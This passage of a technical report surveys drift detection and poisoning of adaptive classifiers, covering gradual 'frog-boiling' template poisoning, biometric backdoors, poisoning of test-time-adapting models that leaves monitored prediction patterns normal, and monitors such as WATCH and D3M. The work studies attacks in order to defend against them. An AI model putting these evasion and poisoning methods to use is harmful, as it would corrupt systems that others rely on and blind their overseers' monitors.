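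| Chart | Small, rare changes: cause unknown | Cause known | Large, frequent changes: cause unknown | Cause known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 143 | 369 | 371 | 370 |
| CUSUM | 189 | 344 | 178 | 344 |
| EWMA | 155 | 343 | 23 | 342 |

Small changes were shifts of half a standard deviation, and large changes were shifts of three standard deviations. The Shewhart chart detected almost every large change immediately, so hardly any bad data entered the reference. The EWMA chart needed more samples to react and updated its reference with them in the meantime. No chart was safe against small changes unless the operator could trace when they began.

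Bad updates here caused more false alarms and fewer true ones. With large changes and unknown causes, the EWMA chart flagged 70% of the out-of-control samples during updating, compared with 82% when the operator could clean the data. Its reference had moved to a point between normal and abnormal behaviour, so normal samples looked more unusual and abnormal ones less so. An authentication system in that state would raise more false alarms about its owner and miss intruders more often.

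Huberts and colleagues recommend updating when the operator can find the cause of an alarm and trace it back. Continuous authentication rarely meets that condition, because a correct password does not show which of the last 20 sessions were the owner's. To undo updates, the system must also have kept the earlier samples or earlier versions of the template, because the current value of an exponential average is not enough.

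Sources disagree on how to restart a monitor after an alarm. *CUSUM Average Run Length* says that every restart needs fresh warm-up observations, because the calculated interval between false alarms doesn't hold without them. Bourazas advises his students to restart with the earlier in-control data once someone has corrected the problem. Using fresh observations gives better statistical guarantees, but if the problem is still there, the monitor will treat it as normal. For a security monitor, reusing the earlier data seems safer when a trustworthy record of it exists.

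### When two causes produce the same data

A better detector can flag a change sooner, but its measurements may still not show whether the change is harmless. Suppose one laptop owner's hold times rise by 1 ms per session because she is typing on a stiffer keyboard, while in another case an intruder is using the laptop and his hold times rise in exactly the same way. If each possible sequence of measurements is as likely in one case as in the other, any rule that uses only those measurements has the same probability of raising an alarm in both. A rule that gives a false alarm for 1% of such owners will catch 1% of such intruders.

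Usually the two cases differ a little. Statisticians measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two cases. The detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 10% and the designer allows false alarms for 1% of owners, no detector can catch more than 11% of intruders. Longer recordings or additional features may increase the distance, but a different formula applied to the same measurements cannot exceed the limit.

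Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar evidence. Yang and colleagues treat a lasting change in typing as ageing, which calls for an update. In *Adaptation of the idea of concept drift to some behavioral biometrics*, Porwik and Doroz (2021) detect changes in behavioural signals with a modified Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and suggest using these changes to distinguish legitimate users from illegitimate ones. Each response is right in some cases, but a significant test result does not show which is right in a given case.

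The same limit applies to monitoring a model's inputs. A rise in recorded blood pressure may mean that the hospital's patients are sicker or that a new device reads too high. If both produce identical records, an input monitor cannot tell which happened. Conformal tests, which measure how unusual new cases are compared with earlier ones, can control the rate of false alarms but cannot identify the cause of a change. A frozen reference kept alongside the moving one shows how far the inputs have moved in total, but not why.

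Telling the two apart requires evidence that would be different in each case. The hospital can compare the new device with an old one or wait to see which patients return, and the laptop can require a password.

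## Deliberate, gradual poisoning of an adaptive classifier

The drift in the examples so far was unintentional. Someone who knows that a system learns from the samples it accepts can also cause drift on purpose, by submitting samples that each pass the check but together move the reference towards his own behaviour. This is a form of poisoning, which means feeding a learning system data chosen to make it learn something wrong. The defender needs to know how far such an attacker could move the reference and what signs would reveal him.

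### From network maps to face templates

The best-known name for this kind of attack, frog-boiling, comes from research on computer networks and refers to the popular story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils. Some file-sharing programs estimate the delay between two computers by placing every computer on a virtual map. Designers had tried to protect these maps by rejecting any report that differed too much from earlier ones. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues, first published in 2009) showed that false reports could stay within the limit every time and still ruin the map.

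With 5% of the computers malicious, the median error in the estimated delays reached 28% after two hours and 57% after 14 hours, compared with less than 15% without an attack. A cruder attack that used random false reports never pushed the error above 22%, even with more than 10% of the computers malicious. Two stronger designs also failed because they limited the size of each step but not the total change. In one, a group of trusted computers determined how much change was normal, and in the other, computers vouched for each other's positions. Chan-Tin and colleagues cite similar attacks on outlier detection going back to 1987.

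In 2012, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues brought the problem to biometrics in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*. They took 60 webcam photographs of each of 40 people and stored the average of ten as each person's template. The system then updated the template with new faces that matched it well. When the template kept only a fixed number of samples, five poisoned samples raised the attacker's chance of passing as the owner with his own face from about 1% to between 10% and 20%. The owner noticed almost nothing at that point. After ten poisoned samples, the attacker's chance was close to 50% for most victims, and the system often rejected the owner. When the template kept all its past samples, the attack needed many more poisoned samples.

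The experiment assumed an attacker who knew everything about the system, and the owner submitted no samples during the attack. A follow-up, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), reports that the attack also succeeded when the attacker knew less, against other matchers, and with several templates per person.

The first experiment also shows that a strict threshold for learning may help little. Biggio and colleagues set the threshold so high that no impostor in their validation photographs reached it. For most people, the system then never learned from the owner's ordinary photographs, yet the attack still worked.

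### How far the centre can move

The difference between the two kinds of memory follows from simple mathematics in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), which studies systems that detect attacks on web servers. The detector stores the average of past samples, called the centre, and accepts a new sample if it lies within a distance *r* of the centre. An accepted sample can therefore move the centre by at most *r* divided by the number of samples in the average.

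If the system keeps all its data, that number grows and each new sample counts for less. Starting from *n* samples, *i* poisoned ones can move the centre by at most

*r* × (1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)) ≤ *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

If the classifier's centre is the average of all samples so far, an attacker needs at least *n*(*e*^*D* − 1) samples to move it by *D* radii, a number that grows exponentially with *D*. With a fixed memory, such as an exponential average with *a* = 1/*n*, each new sample has the same weight when it arrives. Then *i* samples can move the centre by *i*/*n* radii, so moving it twice as far takes only twice as many samples.

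Take a template made from 100 samples that accepts hold times within 15 ms of its centre. The table gives the smallest number of samples that could move the centre a given distance if nobody else contributes any:

| Displacement | All data kept | Exponential average, *a* = 0.01 | Sliding window of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ms (1 radius) | 172 | 100 | 70 |
| 30 ms (2 radii) | 639 | 200 | 117 |
| 45 ms (3 radii) | 1,909 | 300 | 169 |
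| 75 ms (5 radii) | 14,742 | 500 | about 270 |

Kloft and Laskov treat the sliding window as essentially equivalent to the exponential average. They are right that the window's displacement grows in proportion to the number of samples, but in the long run it grows almost twice as fast as the average's, because each new sample replaces the oldest one, which lies further behind than the centre does. The earlier calculation of hidden drift showed the same gap between the two methods.

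They also tested a rule that replaces the stored sample most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. In simulations, the displacement still grew steadily, and faster when the data had more features. With many features, the rule was less secure than the exponential average.

Keeping every sample is a poor solution for a system that has to adapt, because the logarithmic limit on displacement restricts adaptation to the owner's changing behaviour as well as the attacker's poisoning. It also gives little protection early on. With ten enrolment samples instead of 100, an attacker needs only 18 poisoned samples to achieve a displacement of one radius.

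### A limit on the attacker's share

The bounds change completely if the owner keeps using the system. Let *ν* be the attacker's share of the samples that the system learns from. If the centre has moved by *D* radii, each poisoned sample pushes it up to 1/*n* further, while each honest sample pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The expected movement per sample is at most

(*ν* − (1 − *ν*)*D*)/*n*

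This reaches zero at *D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*), and the expected displacement can't exceed that value however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053 radii (0.8 ms in the typing example) at a share of 5%, and 0.25 radii (3.75 ms) at 20%. A larger memory slows the approach to this limit but doesn't change its value.

Kloft and Laskov checked the prediction on recorded web requests. For 20 known attacks on web servers, they calculated that the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic before the detector accepted his attack as normal. They simulated an attack with a predicted share of 15.2%, which failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded when he supplied 16%.

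The calculation assumes that the system accepts every honest sample, which stops being true once the centre has moved far enough. A second theorem drops this assumption but adds a safeguard, in which the system stops learning and restores a safe copy if it rejects more than a share *α* of honest samples. The limit becomes

(*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)) / ((1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*))

With *ν* at 5% and *α* at 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, hardly more than before. The safeguard needs samples known to be legitimate, which a web server's operator may have but a phone usually doesn't.

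Two other assumptions matter more for continuous authentication. One is that honest data stay centred on the starting point, which both theorems assume. If the owner's typing drifts, the centre moves with it, and the formula limits only the extra movement the attacker causes. A monitor that measures only the total movement cannot separate the owner's drift from the attacker's contribution.

The bigger difficulty is the attacker's share of the training data, *ν*. On a busy website, an attacker's data is mixed with data from thousands of honest visitors. In a hijacked laptop session *ν* is 1, so the bound for a fixed memory without honest data applies. A designer could limit *ν*, for example by having the classifier learn from only one unverified sample for every 19 that follow a correct password. That would hold *ν* at 5% or below as long as only the user knows the password, but the template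 would adapt only as fast as verified samples came in.

### Poisoning that leaves the error rates alone

A system that monitors its own error rates might still miss the attack. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) studied attackers who want the system to accept them alongside the owner for a long time. The attackers could stand in front of the camera, but they had only one photograph of the owner and could not alter files on the device. The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of attacker and owner on three face-recognition networks.

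An attack counted as successful if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's ordinary photographs. Over 70% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts when the attacker knew the network, but around 15% did when he had to prepare with a different one. With a matcher that compares each face with the template's average, 9–20% of attacks had succeeded after three attempts and 77–97% after ten, so the first few updates were the best time to intervene.

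Meanwhile, the system rejected the owner and accepted other people about as often as before. This template kept its old samples, so the owner still matched it. The face templates in the 2013 experiments discarded old samples, and the owner was rejected more than 40% of the time after five poisoned samples and more than 90% after ten. Keeping old samples therefore slows an attack but also makes it harder to notice, because the owner has no reason to complain.

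These results describe research systems of that time. The tests used one threshold both for accepting a face and for learning from it, and every accepted face stayed in the template. Face ID discards each description it adds once that description has been used for a limited number of matches, so the success rates don't apply directly to it.

### Checking the direction of updates

Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed a defence that checks the direction of the updates. Poisoned samples have to move the template towards one particular person, so they should all lie on the same side of it, whereas the owner's ordinary variation should scatter around it. An earlier defence used distance instead. It drew a boundary around the template and reversed any series of updates that quickly moved the template's centre across it, but a new beard can move the centre just as quickly.

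For two successive updates, let *u* and *v* be the differences between the template's centre and each new sample. The check calculates

cos *θ* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

which is 1 if both point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose one typing sample differs from the template by +4 ms in hold time and −3 ms in flight time, and the next by −2 and +5 ms. The cosine is −0.85, which looks like random variation. If the differences are −4 and −3 ms, then −5 and −3 ms, the cosine is 0.99, and the check would flag the second update.

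To find out how often honest updates look like this, the researchers compared poisoned sequences with over a million legitimate updates. They grouped each person's photographs by a shared feature, so that the honest updates would also tend to point one way. The equal error rates for telling the two apart were:

| Honest photographs grouped by | EER across three networks |
|---|---|
| Pose | 4.0–6.3% |
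| Age, in three-year spans | 4.5–7.1% |
| Facial hair | 4.8–7.6% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 11.3–14.6% |
| All of these | 5.4–7.9% |

The paper summarises the range as 7–14%. With the check in place, the system caught over 99% of attacks at the second poisoned sample, when it still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's ordinary photographs. It then removed the poisoned samples from the template. An error rate of 7% per pair of updates is too high to explain a 99% detection rate at the second sample, so the early pairs were presumably easier to recognise than the later ones.

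False alarms are the main drawback. If a phone updates once a day and the check wrongly flags 7.7% of updates, the owner gets a false alarm about every 13 days. That would be tolerable if the phone only asked for a passcode, but not if it locked the account. The false alarm rate might be lower for ordinary updates, since these groups were chosen to be difficult.

### When honest change also keeps one direction

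Sunglasses caused the most trouble because they shift every photograph in the same direction in the network's representation of a face. Typing probably has more such cases. A person who practises a password gets faster at most of its keys, so her hold and flight times shrink together, as in the example with a cosine of 0.99. After someone switches to a stiffer keyboard, every sample differs from the old template in a similar way until the template has adapted. A direction check could therefore flag much of the drift that adaptation is supposed to follow.

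Discarding the flagged updates would make this worse, because the template wouldn't change and the alarms would continue, as they do after a sudden jump. Asking for a password when an update is flagged would allow the template to follow drift in the real user's behaviour, while blocking an attacker who didn't know the password.

The experiment is little guide to gradual honest change, because the researchers shuffled the photographs within each group. A beard that grows over a month or a face that ages over ten years might produce more consistent directions than shuffled photographs do. The poisoned sequences also contained none of the owner's samples. On a phone in daily use, her samples would come between the attacker's, and a check that compares only neighbouring updates would work less well.

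Random variation can also hide a direction. If two updates share an offset of length *g* and each has independent random variation of length *σ* spread over many features, the cosine between them is roughly *g*²/(*g*² + *σ*²). It is 0.5 when the two lengths are equal but only 0.04 when the offset is a fifth of the variation. Comparing averages of ten updates rather than single updates would raise that 0.04 to about 0.29. A longer record therefore helps detect slow poisoning, but it delays the alarm.

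No independent group seems to have published a test of the direction check, on faces or on typing. Lovisotto and colleagues tested it only against their own attack, which they designed without taking the check into account. The 99% figure is therefore good evidence that the check stops that attack, but weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues studied another way to poison continuous authentication in *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (2026). They altered a small part of the network's initial training data, using recordings of 51 phone users typing, reading, browsing a gallery and tapping. Between 25% and 48% of the attack samples passed as the victim's, with simple tapping the most vulnerable. On clean data, one typing model's false acceptances rose from 16% to 24%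 and its genuine acceptances fell from 84% to 76%. An operator who tested that model on clean data might well notice the change, although the paper describes performance on such data as largely preserved. Lahrech and colleagues call resilience to poisoning an open problem.

### Models that adapt at test time

Some deployed AI models learn from their inputs much as a self-updating template does. In test-time adaptation, the model updates itself on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, often by making its own predictions more confident. If many users share one model, one user's input can change the answers others receive. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which a few poisoned inputs made such models much less accurate.

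Those experiments may have exaggerated the danger. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that some gave the attacker access to the model's current weights or to other users' inputs, and that others let the attacker poison the model before adaptation began. Without these advantages, the existing attacks did little harm to the more advanced adaptation methods. The paper's own attacks were stronger, and on small images with added corruptions they doubled the average error of seven methods from 18% to about 36%. Two of the seven still had error rates of no more than about 21%.

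They then added safeguards one at a time to the simplest method, which had an error rate of 20% without an attack. A model that didn't adapt got 44% of these images wrong.

| Safeguards | Error when poisoned inputs look confident | Error when they look uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 74% |
| Learn only from confident predictions | 46% | 36% |
| Also vary each input slightly | 24% | 20% |
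| Also average the weights slowly over time | 20% | 20% |

Without safeguards, the poisoned model was worse than one that had never adapted. The confidence threshold works like a template's stricter threshold for learning, and is similarly weak against samples that score well. Slow averaging resembles a small step size *a*. Together, the confidence threshold, slow averaging and varied inputs brought the error back to its level without an attack, so the protected model kept the benefit of adaptation in this case.

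That result concerns attacks that make the model worse for everyone. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, studied attacks that change the answers for selected inputs only. These succeeded about 90% of the time, and existing defences did not stop them. The overall pattern of the model's predictions stayed close to normal. The attacker had to know the original model and get inputs into the same batch as the victim's. An operator without true labels usually monitors this overall pattern, so a normal reading is poor evidence that nobody has poisoned the model.

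## Telling harmless from harmful shifts in a deployed model

A model whose weights stay fixed after release learns nothing from its inputs, so an attacker cannot poison it by feeding it samples. Its error rate can still rise if the patients, the equipment or the right answers change. The operator has to decide which of these changes should trigger an alarm.

### Why an alarm on every change sounds too often

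The simplest monitor tests whether recent inputs come from the same distribution as older ones. A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter, as with the typists whose timing changed while the error rate did not. With 5,000 patients from each period, the test could flag a one-year rise in average age, though the readmission model would probably work as well as before. Repeating the test also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run daily on fresh data, has a 79% chance of raising at least one within 30 days.

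Even a large shift can be harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example in which one of two classes falls from 70% of cases to 30%. The classes lie far apart, so a model that separated them well before the shift still does.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, describes a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits from younger users drop sharply. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, no one needs to act. If a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining. If a change in data format has corrupted the records, someone has to repair the data pipeline. The drift alarm looks the same in all three cases, and staff who keep investigating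 harmless changes may start to ignore it.

### Monitoring the risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that the alarm should depend on the model's risk, which is its expected loss. If a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the risk is simply the error rate. The operator chooses a tolerance *ε*, and the monitor raises an alarm when

*L*ₜ > *U* + *ε*

Here *U* is an upper confidence bound on the risk before release, which the operator calculates once from labelled test cases. *L*ₜ is a lower confidence bound on the running risk, the average risk over all cases since release. Using bounds allows for error in estimating both risks.

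Suppose the readmission model was wrong for 10% of 2,000 test patients. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any bounded loss, gives 97.5% confidence that the true error rate is below

10% + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 2,000)) = 13.0%

With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, the alarm level is 16.0%.

The lower bound is harder to calculate because it must hold at every check. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for one sample size chosen in advance, so someone who checks every month and stops at the first bad result will raise too many false alarms. A crude solution is to divide the permitted false-alarm probability, here 0.025, among the checks. If check number *k* gets a share of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), the shares never add up to more than 1. After *n* patients, the lower bound at check *k* is the observed error rate minus √(ln(*k*(*k* + 1)/0.025)/(2*n*)).

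If the error rate doubles to 20% at release and the hospital learns the outcomes of 500 patients a month, the lower bound is 13.4% after one month. It passes 16.0% in the fifth month, after 2,500 patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds, which detect a rise sooner and allow a check after every patient. As long as the running risk stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two permitted errors, here 5%. This guarantee holds even if the data keep drifting after release.

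Because *U* never moves, a slow decline cannot lower the standard. In the earlier example, accuracy fell by half a percentage point a month, and a monitor with a three-month trailing reference never detected the decline. The risk monitor would detect it eventually, but late, because its running average still includes the good early months. The monthly error rate first exceeds 13% in month 7, but the running rate does not until month 12. With the crude bounds above, the alarm comes only in month 31, when the model is wrong for about a quarter of new patients.

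One remedy is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of them does, since the later tests leave out the early data. The guarantee then covers the average interval between false alarms, not the chance of ever having one. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, testing the current risk instead of the running average with a betting method like the one described below. All of these tests take longest to detect small increases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for its own method, the expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

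The software library MAPIE includes a version of the risk monitor, so operators don't have to program it. They still need labels, which can mislead if staff act on the model's predictions. Suppose the readmission model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return without extra care. If nurses visit all 100 and prevent half of those returns, only 20 come back, and the model seems to have become much less accurate. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses this problem for TREWS, a hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts made clinicians more likely to give high-risk patients antibiotics, and fewer patients died. The alerts' effect may also change as clinicians come to trust the system more, so the measured error rate can drift while the model and the patients stay the same.

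### Betting against "nothing has changed"

The monitor that Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, propose compares the size of each new error with errors the model made earlier. Take a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Once a patient goes home, the monitor calculates a score *v*, such as the difference between the predicted and actual stay. It then works out a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of scores at least as large as the new one:

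*p* = (number of stored scores above *v* + *u* × number of scores equal to *v*) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of stored cases, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The new score counts as equal to itself. If 4 of 99 stored errors are larger than the new one and none is equal to it, *p* lies between 0.04 and 0.05. If nothing has changed, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and earlier values don't help predict the next.

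The monitor tests this by simulating a gambler. She starts with one unit of money, bets on each p-value before seeing it, and then multiplies her money by

*h*(*p*) = 1 + *e*(*p* − 0.5)

The gambler chooses *e* from −1, 0 and 1. With *e* = −1, she bets on small p-values, which mean unusually large errors. A p-value of 0.05 then multiplies her money by 1.45, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. If the model's errors grow until the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, she typically needs about 27 cases to multiply her money by 100 by always betting this way. WATCH spreads the money over all three bets and moves it between them, because nobody knows in advance which way the errors will change.

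The monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's money has grown by a factor of *c*. If nothing has changed, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/*c*. If it were higher, she could stop playing at that point and, on average, finish with more than she started with, which is impossible in a fair game. Setting *c* to 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

WATCH also has a version for long-running use, which works as if a new gambler started with one unit at every case. It raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined money reaches *c*, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least *c* cases.

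### Reweighting for a different mix of cases

The basic betting test still reacts to harmless changes. In an example from Prinster and colleagues, a sepsis model starts being used on more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict. The model's errors become unusually small, so a gambler who bets on large p-values makes money, and the test raises an alarm even though the errors have shrunk.

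WATCH avoids this by giving more weight to stored cases that resemble the current ones. Each case's weight is the estimated ratio of how common such inputs are now to how common they were before. WATCH estimates this ratio by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones.

For example, suppose 80 of 100 stored patients are young and 20 are old, and the model is wrong by more than five days for 4 of the young patients and 8 of the old. An error of five days has a p-value of about 0.12. If half of all new patients are old, 22.5% of new errors exceed five days, so p-values below 0.12 become too common and the gambler profits. Reweighting gives each young patient a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each old patient a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The same error now has a p-value of (4 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5)/100 = 0.225, which matches the rate of such errors among new patients, so the gambler can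 no longer expect to profit.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on US medical expenditure data, where the model gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The ordinary betting test raised an alarm, even though the ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. WATCH raised no alarm and made the ranges narrower, and so more useful. In an experiment with photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for mild or moderate changes in brightness, but it did at the most severe level, when 70% of the images had altered brightness.

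The adjustment depends on the classifier that estimates the weights. In one simulation, logistic regression could not separate old inputs from new ones, so its weights were wrong and WATCH raised an alarm. When a neural network estimated the weights instead, WATCH adapted to the same data without an alarm. An alarm can therefore come from a weakness in the monitor, even when the shift is harmless.

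### A second test on the inputs alone

WATCH also runs a betting test that looks only at the inputs. When this test detects a change, the reweighting begins. Together, the two tests suggest a cause:

| Main test | Inputs-only test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Change | A shift in the inputs that reweighting can handle |
| Alarm | Change | A shift in the inputs too extreme for reweighting |
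| Alarm | Quiet | Concept shift: the same inputs now lead to different outcomes |

In simulations on the medical expenditure data, the tests identified all three situations correctly. Real changes may be harder to classify. If a hospital receives slightly older patients in the same month that a new treatment changes their outcomes, both tests detect a change, and someone using the table would wrongly attribute the problem to the inputs instead of the treatment.

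### How fast it is, and a corrected proof

Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the risk monitor on concept shifts in three datasets. The risk monitor tracked how often the model's range missed the true value, with a tolerance of zero. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm. In the first two columns of results, both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the last two, both averaged 20,000 cases between false alarms.

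| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk monitor, 1% limit | WATCH, average interval | Risk monitor, average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the strict limit, WATCH detected the shifts three to five times as fast as the risk monitor. Under the looser one, its advantage was small on the medical data and disappeared on the bicycle data. It still needed much less computing, at 0.7 seconds per run on the medical data compared with 82 for the risk monitor. The betting test without reweighting detected these shifts just as quickly, so WATCH's detection speed comes from betting on the size of errors. Reweighting helps it avoid needless alarms.

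The first four versions of the paper wrongly stated that weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of data. The 1/*c* bound requires this independence. A 2026 revision gives a counterexample with three observations. Each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but the second helps to predict the third. A gambler who uses this to bet on the third makes an average profit of 8.3% on that bet, even though nothing has changed. The AI model Claude Opus 5 helped to find the error, and the researchers checked the mathematics.

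The corrected theorem adds the condition that a new case may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The shifts that WATCH monitors satisfy this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments. A separate approximation matters more in practice. Once reweighting begins, WATCH compares every new case with the same stored cases, so the p-values are not fully independent. The bound then holds only if there are enough stored cases to represent the true distribution of errors, or if the operator collects a fresh set for each new case.

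### What the reweighting can hide

In the example with young and old patients, the share of predictions wrong by more than five days rose from 12% to 22.5%. WATCH would raise no alarm, because the new mix of patients fully explains the increase. It would widen the model's prediction ranges so that they still contained the true value at the target rate, but a hospital that plans its beds from the single predicted value would be worse off. A risk monitor that counted errors of more than five days would eventually raise an alarm. The two methods therefore use different definitions of harm, and an operator who cares about the average error should monitor it directly.

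Both would miss a change in who is using the system if accuracy stayed the same. Suppose an insurer gains access to the readmission model and uses it to decide which patients to refuse. If the predictions are as accurate for the insurer's customers as for the hospital's patients, the risk has not changed. WATCH's inputs-only test might detect the new customers, but WATCH would respond by starting to reweight. An operator who wants to know about such changes should have somebody investigate whenever reweighting starts.

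An unchanged average error rate can also hide harm to a small group. If the error rate falls from 10% to 9% for nine-tenths of patients and rises from 10% to 19% for the rest, the overall rate is still 10%. A separate monitor for each group would reveal this, but each would have fewer labels and so take longer to raise an alarm.

Finally, like the growing windows described earlier, WATCH's reference set grows with each new case until the inputs-only test detects a change. A slow concept shift that doesn't change the inputs never triggers that test, so the changed cases keep entering the reference set. If it held 1,000 cases before the shift, the changed cases make up a sixth of it after another 200. WATCH usually raises an alarm before then if the shift is large, but a gradual one could partly escape detection.

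### Making a few labels go further

WATCH and the risk monitor both need the true outcome of each case they judge. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce this need by having a second model guess the missing labels. They estimate the risk in two parts:

risk = (average loss on unlabelled cases, using guessed labels) + (average true loss − average loss with guessed labels, on labelled cases)

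Suppose the monitored model is wrong on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled cases, according to labels guessed by the second model. On 100 cases with true labels, its error rate is 15%, but using the guessed labels gives 11%. The guesses therefore underestimate the error rate by about 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 16%. The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the guesses are. Good guesses also make the estimate less variable, so the lower bound passes the alarm level sooner. The full method uses only past data to adjust how much weight the guesses get.

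At each time step in the experiments, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In the first experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs until the risk crossed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the ordinary risk monitor at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no true labels, raised no alarm. It came from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, a paper on models that update themselves. In the second experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions, and the risk crossed the level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the ordinary monitor at about step 530.

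The gain is modest, at 30 or 40 true labels saved out of several hundred. A better second model helps more. In the language experiment, the alarm came at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 guessed the labels, compared with 509 for the weakest of the five models tested. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A hospital that wanted WATCH's 1% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

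### Detection without any labels

If no true outcomes arrive, a monitor can look for inputs for which the training data don't determine the answer. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called D3M. The last layer of the network produces a range of plausible outputs for each input. D3M samples from that range to get many slightly different sets of predictions, then counts how often each set disagrees with the network's main answers.

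Before release, D3M repeatedly draws a batch of held-out cases and records the highest disagreement rate among the sampled sets. This shows how much disagreement is normal. After release, it does the same with a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the rate is higher than in, say, 90% of the earlier batches. It needs neither labels nor the original training data, which a hospital may be unable to keep on the device because of space or privacy limits.

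The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to make models worse. They compared it with several methods, including Detectron, an older method based on disagreement that needs the training data and has to train further models during monitoring. Both had a false alarm rate of about 10%. The table shows how often they detected the shift from 10, 20 or 50 new cases:

| Data | D3M: 10 | D3M: 20 | D3M: 50 | Detectron: 10 | Detectron: 20 | Detectron: 50 |
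|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Photographs, newly collected | 40% | 45% | 74% | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tumour slides, other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M's detection rate was generally somewhat lower than Detectron's, and it varied a lot between runs. On the heart data with 50 cases, its standard deviation was 33 percentage points. This variation probably explains why D3M's average rate was lower with 20 cases than with 10.

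In a test closer to the intended use, Nguyen and colleagues used real hospital records to train a model to predict which patients would die within 14 days. When they trained it on records from before 2018 and ran it on later ones, its performance hardly fell and D3M raised few alarms. Its performance dropped clearly when they instead trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and ran it on older patients, and D3M detected this change about as well as the best alternatives.

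Like any monitor that uses only inputs, D3M cannot detect a pure concept shift, and its theory assumes that none occurs. When D3M raises no alarm, it means only that the new inputs are of a kind the model learned to handle.

### Has the population changed, or the data pipeline?

An alarm about the inputs also does not show whether the world has changed or only the records. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because users really listen less, in which case more of them are likely to cancel. It can also fall because a fault stops the pipeline from matching some users to their listening history, so that it may record their activity as zero while they listen as much as ever.

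Methods for estimating a model's performance without new labels usually assume one of these explanations. Leest and colleagues measured the error in these estimates when the assumption is false. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming the population changed | Assuming the records changed |
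|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The pipeline lost data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was true. When both things had changed, doing nothing gave a better estimate than either.

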